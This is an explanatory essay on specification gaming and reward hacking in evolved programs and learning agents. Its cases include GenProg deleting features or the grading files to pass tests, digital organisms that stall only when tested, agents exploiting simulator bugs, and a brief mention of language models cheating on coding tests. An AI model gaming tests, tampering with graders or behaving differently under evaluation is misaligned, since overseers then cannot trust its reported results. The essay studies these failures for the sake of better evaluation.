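In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, wanted to produce many different programs for the same job. If the programs failed on different occasions, a majority vote could override the failures. He used genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are programs.

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a program for stopping an aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable that pulls tape off two drums, and a computer controls the pressure of the brakes on the drums. For every 10 metres of cable, the program received the length of cable already out and the speed of the drums, and set the pressure for the next 10 metres. A simulator then calculated where the aircraft stopped and what forces acted on it along the way.

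A program's score was the sum of its penalties, so zero was perfect. It received penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, if the pull on the cable or tape exceeded 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot's deceleration exceeded 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or if the hook pulled harder than the aircraft's structure could bear. Aircraft weighed between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. Heavy, fast aircraft need hard braking, which easily damages light ones, so Feldt expected a good program to take many generations to evolve.

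Instead, almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, according to Lehman and colleagues. Feldt first suspected the evolutionary algorithm, found no bug there, and turned to the simulator. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) explains that in one particular state of the simulation, the programs returned not-a-number (NaN), a special value computers use for results that have no meaning, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator didn't handle this value correctly and reported that the aircraft had stopped without any energy being spent.

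Feldt doesn't say which line of the simulator failed, but NaN makes such failures likely because any test of whether it is greater than some number comes out false. If a program applies a penalty only when the force on the cable is greater than 360 kilonewtons, it applies none when the force is NaN. The simulator may have accepted the landing because it never checked that the force was a number.

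The 2018 collection gives a different account of this part, in which the programs caused a force too large to store, so the number rolled over to zero and counted as perfectly gentle braking. Whole numbers roll over this way, but Feldt's evolved programs used floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions. The simulator in his published experiment was written in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes a special value for infinity.

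The two versions may describe parts of the same chain of events. Some programs in the published experiment could use the exponential function, which quickly produces infinity, and the sine function, which returns NaN for infinity. Java converts NaN to zero when it needs a whole number. This explanation is only a guess. Feldt's 2002 account is preferable because he wrote it much closer to the event and it fits the type of number the programs used. The collection also places the aircraft on an aircraft carrier, while his 1998 paper places it on a runway. Feldt is one of the collection's many authors, so the differences probably came from memory or editing.

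Feldt writes that all solutions in the population "soon used the exploit" after it appeared in one program, and that he easily spotted the fault when he traced a simulated landing step by step. He fixed the simulator, checked it again for similar faults and started the experiment over.

Feldt's later results, from a working simulator, show how implausible the perfect scores in the first few generations had been. He did 80 runs, each with 1,000 programs and 200 generations, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 simulated landings. The best of the 80 still failed on 392 landings, and the average program failed on about 1,300.

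In 1998 he wrote that it was "crucial that the evaluation environment is free from errors", because the same environment judges every program. He called it a single point of failure. He wanted programs that fail in different ways, but a fault in the simulator can lead every program in a run to the same exploit, and they will then all fail together on a real aircraft. By 2002 he had also drawn a more positive lesson, that the algorithm "had helped us debug our software", and he was designing a tool that would deliberately evolve software tests.

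He also quoted another researcher, Peter Bentley, who complained that such bugs are never reported in publications. This was slightly overstated, since Sims had reported his in 1994, at least in outline.

### Robots that walked up walls

Most of these exploits stayed in the laboratory, where they took up some of the researchers' time. In the video game NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), released in 2005, robots evolved while people played. Players trained a team of robots by deciding which behaviour earned points and by building an arena. They could put up walls, for example, to teach the robots to get around obstacles.

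During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk up and over the walls. Lehman and colleagues attributed this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine that handled the game's movement and collisions. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to go around the walls.

The wiggle scored well because the score presumably rewarded the robots for getting somewhere, however they did it. The wall failed to stop them because of a bug in engine code that the developers hadn't written, so a careful reading of their own software would not have revealed it. The search kept finding the bug, so it can't have been very hard to find by trying thousands of small variations in how a robot moves. Human players move a character by pressing a few keys and would seldom produce the same wiggle.

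The account does not include which movement triggered the bug or how the developers stopped it. The bug was easy to notice because someone watching the game's screen would see a robot walking up a wall.

### Hide-and-seek, 2019

Reinforcement learning produced the same sort of exploit on a far larger scale. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which one team of agents hid and the other searched. At each step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of view and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The agents could push boxes and ramps around and lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

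Both teams trained by playing against each other, so every improvement on one side changed the problem for the other. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter's wall and climb over, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. With the standard settings, reaching this stage took 132 million games, or nearly 32 billion simulation steps. The number of games was more than 5,000 times the number of creatures in one of Sims's runs, but they took only 34 hours because many computers ran games at the same time.

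With more training, the seekers found a way past the locked ramps. They brought a box to a ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, held on to it and rode it across the floor to the shelter. Baker and colleagues called this box surfing.

The agents could move a box while standing on it because of a simplification in the simulator. They had no legs, and the simulator moved them by applying a force to their bodies wherever they were standing. An agent that held the box it was standing on therefore pulled the box along with it. A person who tried this would push the box backwards with their feet as hard as they pulled it forwards, and the box would stay where it was. The simulator applied no opposite force to balance the one on the agent. This was part of the design, whereas in Sims's jumpers a missing opposite force came from a bug, and it caused no trouble as long as the agents stayed on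 the floor.

Other exploits were closer to bugs. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by using a quirk in how the simulator handled contact between objects. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running, away from the arena and the seekers. Baker and colleagues stopped hiders from running away by adding a penalty for leaving the play area, much as Sims had changed his test to stop the towers.

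After further training, the hiders prevented the seekers from box surfing by learning to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps before the seekers could move. The researchers didn't have to intervene, and the simplification in the simulator remained. Because the two teams trained against each other, an exploit that worked well for the seekers gave the hiders a strong incentive to prevent it. The researchers wrote that they hadn't known their environment allowed some of the strategies the agents found.

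## Programs that passed the test without doing the task

Baker's hide-and-seek agents earned their score in a simulated world, but candidate programs usually get theirs from a test suite. GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolution, exploited many gaps in its tests. It is unusually well documented because its makers published the repairs and other researchers examined them one by one.

### How GenProg works

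Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg in 2009. The user supplies a buggy C program and a test suite. Most of the tests already pass and cover behavior the program should keep, but at least one fails because of the bug. GenProg then looks for a patch, a small change to the code, that makes all the tests pass.

GenProg records which statements run during each test and concentrates its changes on those that run during the failing one. It can delete a statement, insert another in front of it, or replace it with another, according to *ARJA* (2017), a paper on a later repair tool. It only copies new statements from elsewhere in the same program, because its makers assumed that a programmer who got something wrong in one place had probably got it right in another.

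GenProg runs each patched candidate on the test suite and scores it by a weighted count of the tests it passes. High scorers become the parents of the next generation, and the search stops when a candidate passes every test or time runs out. Suppose the faulty program passes five tests worth 1 point each and fails a sixth worth 10. It scores 5, and a perfect repair scores 15. Any other candidate that passes all six tests also scores 15.

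Relying on tests was controversial at the time, according to *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Many researchers preferred formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, but ordinary software seldom has one. The paper acknowledges that tests are only a partial specification, and that it is always possible to write a program that satisfies a partial specification but fails the full one.

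*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), the slides of a conference talk, describes how GenProg removed a feature from a small web server called nullhttpd, one of the first programs its makers tried it on. The server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. One test covered the hole, and five covered other functions, such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing the POST function, which none of the other five tests needed. When the researchers added a sixth test of normal behaviour, GenProg produced a good repair.

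### An empty list, a deleted file and a long sleep

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

A list is out of order if some item comes before a smaller one. An empty list has no items, so it is never out of order, whatever the input was. A correct sorter must also output exactly the items it was given, but the tests didn't check this. The omission would rarely matter with a human programmer, who might put two numbers in the wrong order but would be unlikely to discard them all. GenProg could discard them easily, because the program it was repairing only had to stop before printing anything. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair here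 too.

The second exploit came from work on repairing compiled programs instead of their source code. The test compared each candidate's output file with a file containing the correct output. In Weimer's account, the winning candidate deleted the file with the correct output and produced no output of its own, so the comparison found no difference. Lehman and colleagues add that after several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, after which the scoring function gave the others perfect scores too.

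This could happen only because the comparison treated a missing target as a match and the candidates could delete the files that the test used to grade them. If only the comparison had been corrected, one deletion would have given every later candidate a failing score. It is safer to keep the targets where no candidate can reach them, much as Lenat had to put part of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach. Like H59's entry on the list of discoverers, the deletion changed what the score was computed from. Unlike H59's trick, it also raised the scores of other candidates that had done nothing unusual.

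Lehman and colleagues cite a short paper for this story, *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), but it doesn't mention the deletion. It does describe the conditions that made one possible. Randomly altered machine instructions can do almost anything, so the researchers protected their own computers by running the candidates in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The target files, however, were presumably inside the virtual machine with the candidates. Weimer's slides are the better source for the episode, since he worked on the project and gave the talk only three years later.

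The third exploit got around a limit on processor time, which the researchers used to stop candidates stuck in an infinite loop. Processor time counts only the time the processor spends running a program. A program can have the operating system pause it, which is called sleeping, and it uses almost no processor time while it sleeps. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, so they never finished and never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

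It is less clear that sleeping earned a high score. A program that sleeps forever prints nothing, so it can pass only a test that looks for the absence of something. Weimer describes one such test, which passes any program whose output doesn't contain a certain bad string. But he lists the sleepers among candidates that were simply a nuisance. Some of these used up memory until the operating system killed programs at random, including GenProg itself. Others sent so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the researchers were renting, warned them that they looked like spammers. Lehman and colleagues present the sleeping as a response to the limit, but the limit may only have removed the looping programs and left the sleeping ones.

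Weimer suggested that anyone writing tests for a repair program should ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass them. The last case came from experience with the programming language PHP, where a repair that crashed every time had passed.

PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg's test harness (the software that ran the tests) ran it with the copy of PHP that GenProg had just patched. A bad patch could therefore break the script that was supposed to detect it. When a program ends on a Unix system, it leaves a status number. One part of the number records whether the program crashed, and another holds an exit code, in which zero means success. The harness checked only the exit code, which is also zero after a crash, so it accepted patches that made PHP crash while running the script.

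Some of the tests that came with large open-source programs were faulty in simpler ways. One passed only if the date was before 31 December 2012. Another generated an identifier beginning with 999 but, because of a typo, checked that it began with 9996. If the fourth character was a random digit, any candidate passed that test one time in ten.

### Fifty-five repairs, or two

In 2012 Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported a much larger trial of their program GenProg in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, including PHP, for $8 each. They counted a patch as a fix if it passed the tests.

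Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the correct output for every input in the test suite, and then asked whether the plausible patches removed the bug. They did the same for RSRepair, a related system that replaces evolution with random search, and AE, another related system that tries patches in a fixed order.

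| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | none (new system) | 27 of 105 | 3 |

The researchers had run GenProg several times on each of the 55 bugs, and it had produced 414 patches. Only 110 of these were plausible. The other 304, all for two programs, gave wrong output on at least one of the inputs used to test them. PHP accounted for 167, which the harness had accepted because of faults like the one described above. The other 137 were for libtiff, a set of tools for image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the tool exited with code zero, whatever image it had produced. Qi and colleagues call such checks "weak proxies" and believe that libtiff's developers wrote these.

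Most of the plausible patches were also wrong. Of the 110, 104 only removed a piece of the program or made it stop early. In a typical case, only the test that exposed the bug used a particular feature, so deleting the code it exercised made the failure disappear without breaking any other test.

One libtiff bug was in a check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. GenProg's patches removed the check, reopening an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do routine jobs, such as decompressing files.

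Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. For each suspect statement, it can make a condition always true or always false, insert an early return from the function, or delete the statement. It works through up to 500 suspect statements in a fixed order, without evolution or copied code. As the table shows, Kali did at least as well as any of the three earlier systems. The researchers didn't recommend it for repairing software, but they found its patches useful for diagnosis because they often marked the exact lines that needed changing.

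This comparison strongly suggests that GenProg's more elaborate search contributed little on these bugs. Many of the patches that GenProg can make are deletions, which can pass a weak test suite just as repairs can. Correct repairs were scarce. Qi and colleagues mention a later tool whose possible patches included correct ones for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches.

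The score also gave GenProg little guidance toward a repair, because most of the bugs had only one failing test. The faulty program already passed all the others, which left almost no partial credit for getting closer to a repair. Qi and colleagues note that evolution can easily turn into random search under such conditions, and the researchers who built RSRepair had reported finding patches faster with random search.

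Qi and colleagues corrected the harness, added tests that exposed each of the bad patches, and reran GenProg. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs. All of them passed the tests, but none was correct. After the team added two more tests to catch these, GenProg found nothing. By contrast, extra tests had led to good repairs for Weimer's web server and sorter. A better test can remove an exploit, but the search then succeeds only if it can reach a correct solution.

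GenProg's low number of correct repairs may depend partly on what counts as a repair. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) attributes the gap between the 55 repairs first reported and the 2 later judged correct partly to bugs whose correct behaviour the tests did not fully specify, and to possible subjectivity in judging patches. Its own version of GenProg for Java correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs, including 4 that no other tool in the comparison repaired, which suggests that the basic idea sometimes works. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of function with nothing to repair, so failures on those should not count against GenProg.

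In a 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that a patch can be acceptable without matching the developers' own. One repair to openldap, a directory server, removed a faulty loop, which limited one kind of tag to 127 values. The program defines only 30 such tags, so the limit made no difference in practice. Another repair closed a security hole in a web server's copy of PHP but stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. When the researchers replayed about 12,000 old requests, the share that gave different results was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

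These examples show that deleting a feature can be a reasonable emergency measure, particularly if nobody is available to write a proper patch, but they don't justify the figure of 55. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch passed the tests that were supposed to have approved it, which doesn't depend on any judgement about what developers prefer. For each incorrect patch that did pass, Qi and colleagues supplied tests that it fails, so anyone can check that it is wrong.

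### Tests that the search had not seen

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published by Smith, Barr and colleagues in 2015, the same year as Qi and colleagues' analysis, measured the problem with a standard method from machine learning, in which researchers hold back some of the data to check what a system has learned from the rest. This required many faulty programs with two good test suites each, so the researchers used 998 faulty versions of six small programs from the homework of an introductory programming course. One of the six, for example, finds the median of three numbers. For each program, the instructor had written one test suite from the text of the assignment, and the researchers built the other mostly with a tool that generates tests to cover every branch of a model solution.

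GenProg or RSRepair repaired each program using one test suite, and the researchers then ran the repaired program on the other suite. A patch that passed every test in the first suite but failed some in the second was overfitted, the term for a model that fits its training data but does worse on new data.

The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite hadn't covered well. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. The tools produced better patches when the suite covered more of the program, and when they used the instructor's tests instead of automatically generated ones.

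The students overfitted too. They could submit their homework as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned only how many of the instructor's tests had passed, which is close to the information GenProg gets. There was no significant difference between how much the students and the tools overfitted. The students had also read the assignment, so even someone who knows what a program is for can write a patch that fails beyond the tests. But these were beginners' programs of about 20 lines, and Smith and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to larger software.

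The term "overfitting" covers exploits such as a sorter that returns nothing, but also a patch that handles nine cases properly and misses a tenth. Program repair researchers mostly used neutral terms like this. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) calls a patch plausible if it passes all the tests, and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". These terms describe the patch and its relation to the tests, not how the repair program arrived at it. In his talk, however, Weimer compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told and points out that nobody mentioned washing.

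Automatically generating more tests has helped less than one might hope. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports that, on 224 Java bugs, the extra tests could change the resulting patch but were not effective at turning an incorrect patch into a correct one. A tool can easily generate new inputs, but it has only the faulty program to work out the right outputs from, so somebody still has to specify what the program should do. Tests are still the usual check on automatic repairs, including those by language models, some of which have also cheated on coding tests.

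### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

GenProg's candidates passed tests that were too weak. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying programs, had a test that measured the right thing but in the wrong environment. These programs, which he and his colleagues call digital organisms, evolve without a fitness function. An organism that performed certain tasks on its input numbers ran its code faster, and so copied itself faster.

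Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate by becoming robust, so that mutations do them less harm. Because they could also cope by copying themselves faster, he tried to prevent increases in speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the others to the population, which should have kept copying rates from rising.

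The organisms' replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria eventually traced the rise to the test environment, which always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. Back in the population, they performed the tasks and multiplied faster than before.

An organism could pass the test without any awareness of it. Suppose two fast mutants arise by chance, one that is fast on every input and one that is fast on most inputs but stalls on the numbers used in the test. The system eliminates the first and keeps the second. Ofria intended each check only to remove fast organisms, but it also selected for organisms that behaved differently under test.

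He then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the ordinary environment, so that organisms could not recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half of the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test and so passing. In the ordinary environment, about half of such organisms would then perform the task and copy themselves faster.

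A 50 per cent chance of detection is weak protection when mutants keep arriving. If ten mutants with this behaviour arise independently, the chance that at least one escapes detection is 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9 per cent. Even if they perform the task nine times out of ten, that chance is still about 65 per cent. One survivor may be enough, because its descendants can spread. The test ran only after a mutation, so exact copies of a survivor didn't have to pass it again.

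The problem was finally fixed by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and immediately eliminating any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Elimination no longer depended on a single measurement in a separate place, so organisms gained nothing by behaving differently there.

The account doesn't give copying rates or the number of generations each change took. It appeared in 2018 and relates to research published in 2001, but Ofria, who co-wrote it, was the person who had to find the fault.

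### Food, poison, food, poison

Random inputs did solve a simpler problem of the same kind. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill when they learn a new one. The researchers evolved networks that could change their own connections while they ran, to see whether networks made of separate modules would forget less. Each network encountered a series of objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them, so it could learn which were food and which were poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, because otherwise the networks could have evolved with the answers built in and had nothing to learn.

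Some of the best networks had almost no connections. They ignored most of their input, including the information needed to tell one object from another, and still made the right choices. The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could do well by reversing its response each time.

The researchers had made it unpredictable which objects were edible but had overlooked a pattern in the order of presentation. They fixed this by presenting the objects in random order. If food and poison are equally likely at every turn, a network that alternates is right only half the time.

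## Game-playing programs that found bugs in games

A game already keeps score or declares a winner, so researchers who want an optimiser to play it don't have to write a fitness function or a test suite. The game's makers designed its scoring and rules for human players, and usually tested them by having people play. Between 1997 and 2018, several game-playing programs won matches or got high scores by exploiting bugs and loopholes that people had missed.

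### A five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. The final project was a tournament between programs that played five-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe, on a board without edges. According to Lehman and colleagues, most students submitted programs that searched ahead through possible moves. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm called SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution). In *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen used the same method to evolve players for small Go boards, and these players beat a simple computer opponent within a few hundred generations.

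The five-in-a-row network received the state of the board and returned the coordinates of its next move. Because the board was infinite, the student had the network compute the coordinates with an exponential function, which covers a wide range of values. An input of 5 gives a coordinate of about 148, and an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million. Networks could therefore place a stone extremely far from all the others, and those that did so on their first move won many games.

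The programs that played a distant stone won because their opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. At one byte per square, a stone 8,100 squares away in both directions would require about 66 megabytes, more than many personal computers had in 1997, and one 1.2 million squares away would require about 1.4 million megabytes. A program that stored only a list of the occupied squares would have avoided the crash.

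Lehman and colleagues call this the "Tic-tac-toe Memory Bomb". Theirs seems to be the only account, and it appeared 21 years after the tournament, so it is unclear what anyone in the class called the trick. Miikkulainen is a co-author, which makes the outline of the story credible. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the training, but selection could favour the distant move only if the evolving networks played against programs that crashed. The student probably trained the network against programs similar to the other students' programs.

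### Strategy-game players that crashed the game

A few researchers set out to find faults in this way. Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008), in *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, evolved computer players for Rise of Atlantis, a strategy game under development at the Technical University of Braunschweig. In this turn-based game, players command heroes and troops, who gather resources, trade with villages and fight. The researchers hoped that the computer players' winning strategies would expose flaws that could spoil the game for people.

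The evolving players competed only against each other, like the agents in the later hide-and-seek game. Each generation started with 128 players. The computer matched them at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 were left, then bred those 32 to refill the population. A player's fitness was its ability to avoid losing, not a score calculated by a formula.

Salge and colleagues report that several players developed ways to crash the game. Crashing gave them an advantage. A match that crashed presumably had no loser, so the player survived it, while only one player in four survived an average generation.

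One of these ways required a series of steps that a human tester would hardly have tried:

1. The player stopped feeding one of its heroes. A starving hero becomes worse at everything, including hiring people.
2. The player sent the starving hero to hire troops in a village. The game calculated how many people the hero could hire from the hero's efficiency, and the result was zero, so the game created a troop of zero people.
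3. One person in the troop died, and the count went from 0 to −1. The game removed a troop only when a death brought its count to exactly zero, so this one stayed.
4. The troop of minus one could not die, and it produced food and gold every turn. When it fought, the game crashed.

The researchers called these troops "zombie units". They don't explain the free food and gold, but the game's upkeep rule may be the reason. Each person in a troop cost one unit of food and one piece of gold per turn, so a troop of −1 would have cost −1 of each, adding one of each to the player's stores.

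Another player became rich by hiring as many people as it could to harvest grain, which it sold to the nearest village. The price should have collapsed once the village had more grain than it could ever eat, but the game didn't let any price fall below one piece of gold, half the normal price of grain. A person who harvests h units of grain per turn eats one unit and is paid one piece of gold, which the sale of a second unit covers even at the lowest price. The other h − 2 units are profit, however much grain the village already has. Anyone who harvested more than two units per turn helped to pay for more harvesters, so the workforce grew exponentially. This calculation leaves out the costs of hiring and transport.

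Salge and colleagues lowered the minimum price, and the strategy disappeared. They left another strategy alone, hiring more troops early on than a player could afford to keep, because it looked fun for human players. They judged each strategy, foreseen or not, by how it affected the fun of the game. Their paper uses the words "exploits", "loopholes" and "bugs".

The researchers tried three designs for the players. The simplest, in which every unit followed its own motives, such as hunger or fear, was the best at finding both strategies and bugs. They attribute this to its speed, which let it play more games in the same time.

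### Mario and Tetris

Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, wrote a program that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. Murphy (2013) presented it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a note that the work was "100% real".

Murphy measured progress using the console's memory instead of the scores that the games display. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games usually keep facts such as the player's position or number of lives at fixed places in it. A program called learnfun examined a short recording of Murphy playing and looked for places where the numbers tended to go up. A single number is often not enough to track progress. When Mario finishes level 4 of world 1 in Super Mario Bros., he goes to level 1 of world 2, so the level number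 falls. Learnfun therefore made ordered lists of places and compared them the way a dictionary orders words, so that the world number counts first and the level number matters only if the worlds are equal. The score of a game state depended on how many of these lists had risen, with more weight on the lists that had risen most reliably in the recording.

A second program, playfun, tried to raise that score. It ran the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save a game at any moment and return to it later. For each sixth of a second of play, playfun considered about 40 short sequences of button presses. It played out about 40 possible continuations of each one, most of them several seconds long, and kept the sequence that led to the best results. Every 16 seconds of play took about an hour to compute.

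Murphy described the program as "happy to exploit bugs in the game". In one scene, Mario bounced off a Goomba, a mushroom-shaped enemy that he kills by landing on it, and rose towards the feet of another. The second Goomba died, although a person would have expected Mario to die. Mario had just passed the top of his jump when they touched, and the game counted any contact while he was moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy was above him. The extra bounce carried him to a platform that he could not have reached otherwise.

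Playfun found the bounce because its continuations ran on the game's own code, and the ones in which Mario survived came out ahead.

Murphy also found loopholes in the score he had made. Some of the numbers that learnfun chose were timers, or markers that tracked the position in the background music, and these went up even when Mario stood still. The program sometimes favoured pressing no buttons so strongly that it considered nothing else, until Murphy capped the weight of any one sequence. In another scene, Mario jumped into an easily avoidable pit. Murphy thinks this gave the program its best score, because losing a life only set Mario back by one screen and the score didn't count lives.

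Playfun's best-known exploit was in Tetris, where the player fits falling pieces together and loses when the pile reaches the top. The program stacked the pieces badly, and just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed it.

Once the pile was almost at the top, continuing to play would always end in a loss, probably with lower numbers in memory. The pause button, which worked as Nintendo intended, kept the numbers where they were. The score included no penalty for stopping, so pausing was the best move available every time playfun chose.

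### A boat that circled in a lagoon

In 2016 OpenAI used the boat-racing game CoastRunners, along with other racing games, in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. But OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course.

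The trained agent drove into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, timed so that it knocked over the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by finishing the race normally.

A boat circling in the lagoon could hit three more targets on every lap without ever running out, while a boat that raced to the finish passed only a limited number before the race ended. Given enough time, the circling boat would outscore any boat that finished. Circling was also easy to learn, because each target gave points immediately and crossing the finish line gave none.

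The agent's 20 per cent lead over human players in CoastRunners was modest. Feldt's aircraft brakes and Krcah's towers scored so well that the researchers looked for a fault, but someone who read only the benchmark results for CoastRunners could have concluded that the agent was somewhat better than people at racing boats. OpenAI doesn't report how many people played or how good they were. The players may also have been trying to win the race, while the agent was maximising points.

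Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, attributed the problem to a "misspecified" reward function. Earlier that year, Amodei had co-written the paper that named reward hacking, but the post doesn't use that term. They suggested three ways to avoid such problems. The agent could imitate human players, who would nearly always try to finish the race. People could rate what the agent did, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the purpose of a race is to finish it. They warned that the last method could also go wrong, because what holds in most racing games may not hold in a new one.

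### Q\*bert's million points

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg tested whether a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could compete with newer methods at Atari games. One of the eight games they used was Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube by landing on it, while enemies chase him. The next level begins when all the cubes have changed.

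The algorithm, called an evolution strategy, keeps a single policy. Here the policy is a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers that receives the screen image and chooses a joystick movement. In each round, the computer makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and has each copy play one game. It ranks the copies by score and combines the best 50 into the next policy, giving more weight to higher-ranked copies. Training took ten hours on 400 processors.

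A copy's influence depends only on its rank, so a copy that wins its round with a million points has no more influence than one that wins with 20,000. The top copy gets about 8 per cent of the total weight. One lucky game therefore changes the policy only a little, and the policy will learn an exploit only if copies keep finding it.

The policies found two exploits in Q\*bert. In one, a policy collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The researchers hadn't ended games at the first death because they wanted policies to be able to learn strategies that use several lives. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, killing the enemy gave enough points to earn an extra life, so the policy could repeat the trick. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter,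 later wrote that the game didn't count the jump as a lost life, which turned out to be a known bug. The later explanation looks like a correction. If it is right, the trick used a fault in the game and not just a badly balanced rule.

The other exploit earned far more points. The policy completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not go on to the second level. Instead, the cubes blinked and the score rose to close to 1 million before the game reached the researchers' limit on its length. The previous best score by a program was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The game's own counter only goes up to 99,999, so it went back to zero several times.

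The exploit was unreliable. When the researchers tested the final policy in 30 games that differed slightly at the start, 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. If the other eight games all ended at about the same score, these figures imply that each scored roughly 970,000 points and that the low-scoring games averaged only a few thousand. The researchers trained three policies in this way, and the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

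Chrabaszcz and colleagues called it "an in-game bug" and wrote that they didn't know why it happened. Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, couldn't explain it either. "This certainly doesn't look right," he said, according to the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, but he doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports that he made the comment on Twitter. The program had played the version for the Atari 2600, a home console, and Davis said he wasn't familiar with that version's code. His remark supports the view that something had gone wrong, but it doesn't establish whether the fault was in the game.

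The researchers ran the game in an emulator, so the fault may have been in the emulator rather than the game. Several players suspected this because they had played the 2600 version for decades without seeing the blinking. One participant in *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, a discussion that LS650 (2018) started on a forum for Atari players, claimed to have seen it once on a real console but didn't know how he had triggered it.

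In 2020 another participant, ChildOfCv, posted a theory based on how the game uses its memory. The game stores a list of enemies' horizontal positions, one for each row, followed directly by the timer that counts down the bonus at the end of a level. The snake Coily is known to sometimes jump two squares at once. If he did this from near the bottom just as the player completed the level, he would land in a row that doesn't exist, and the game would keep writing his position over the timer. The timer would never reach zero, so the level would never end.

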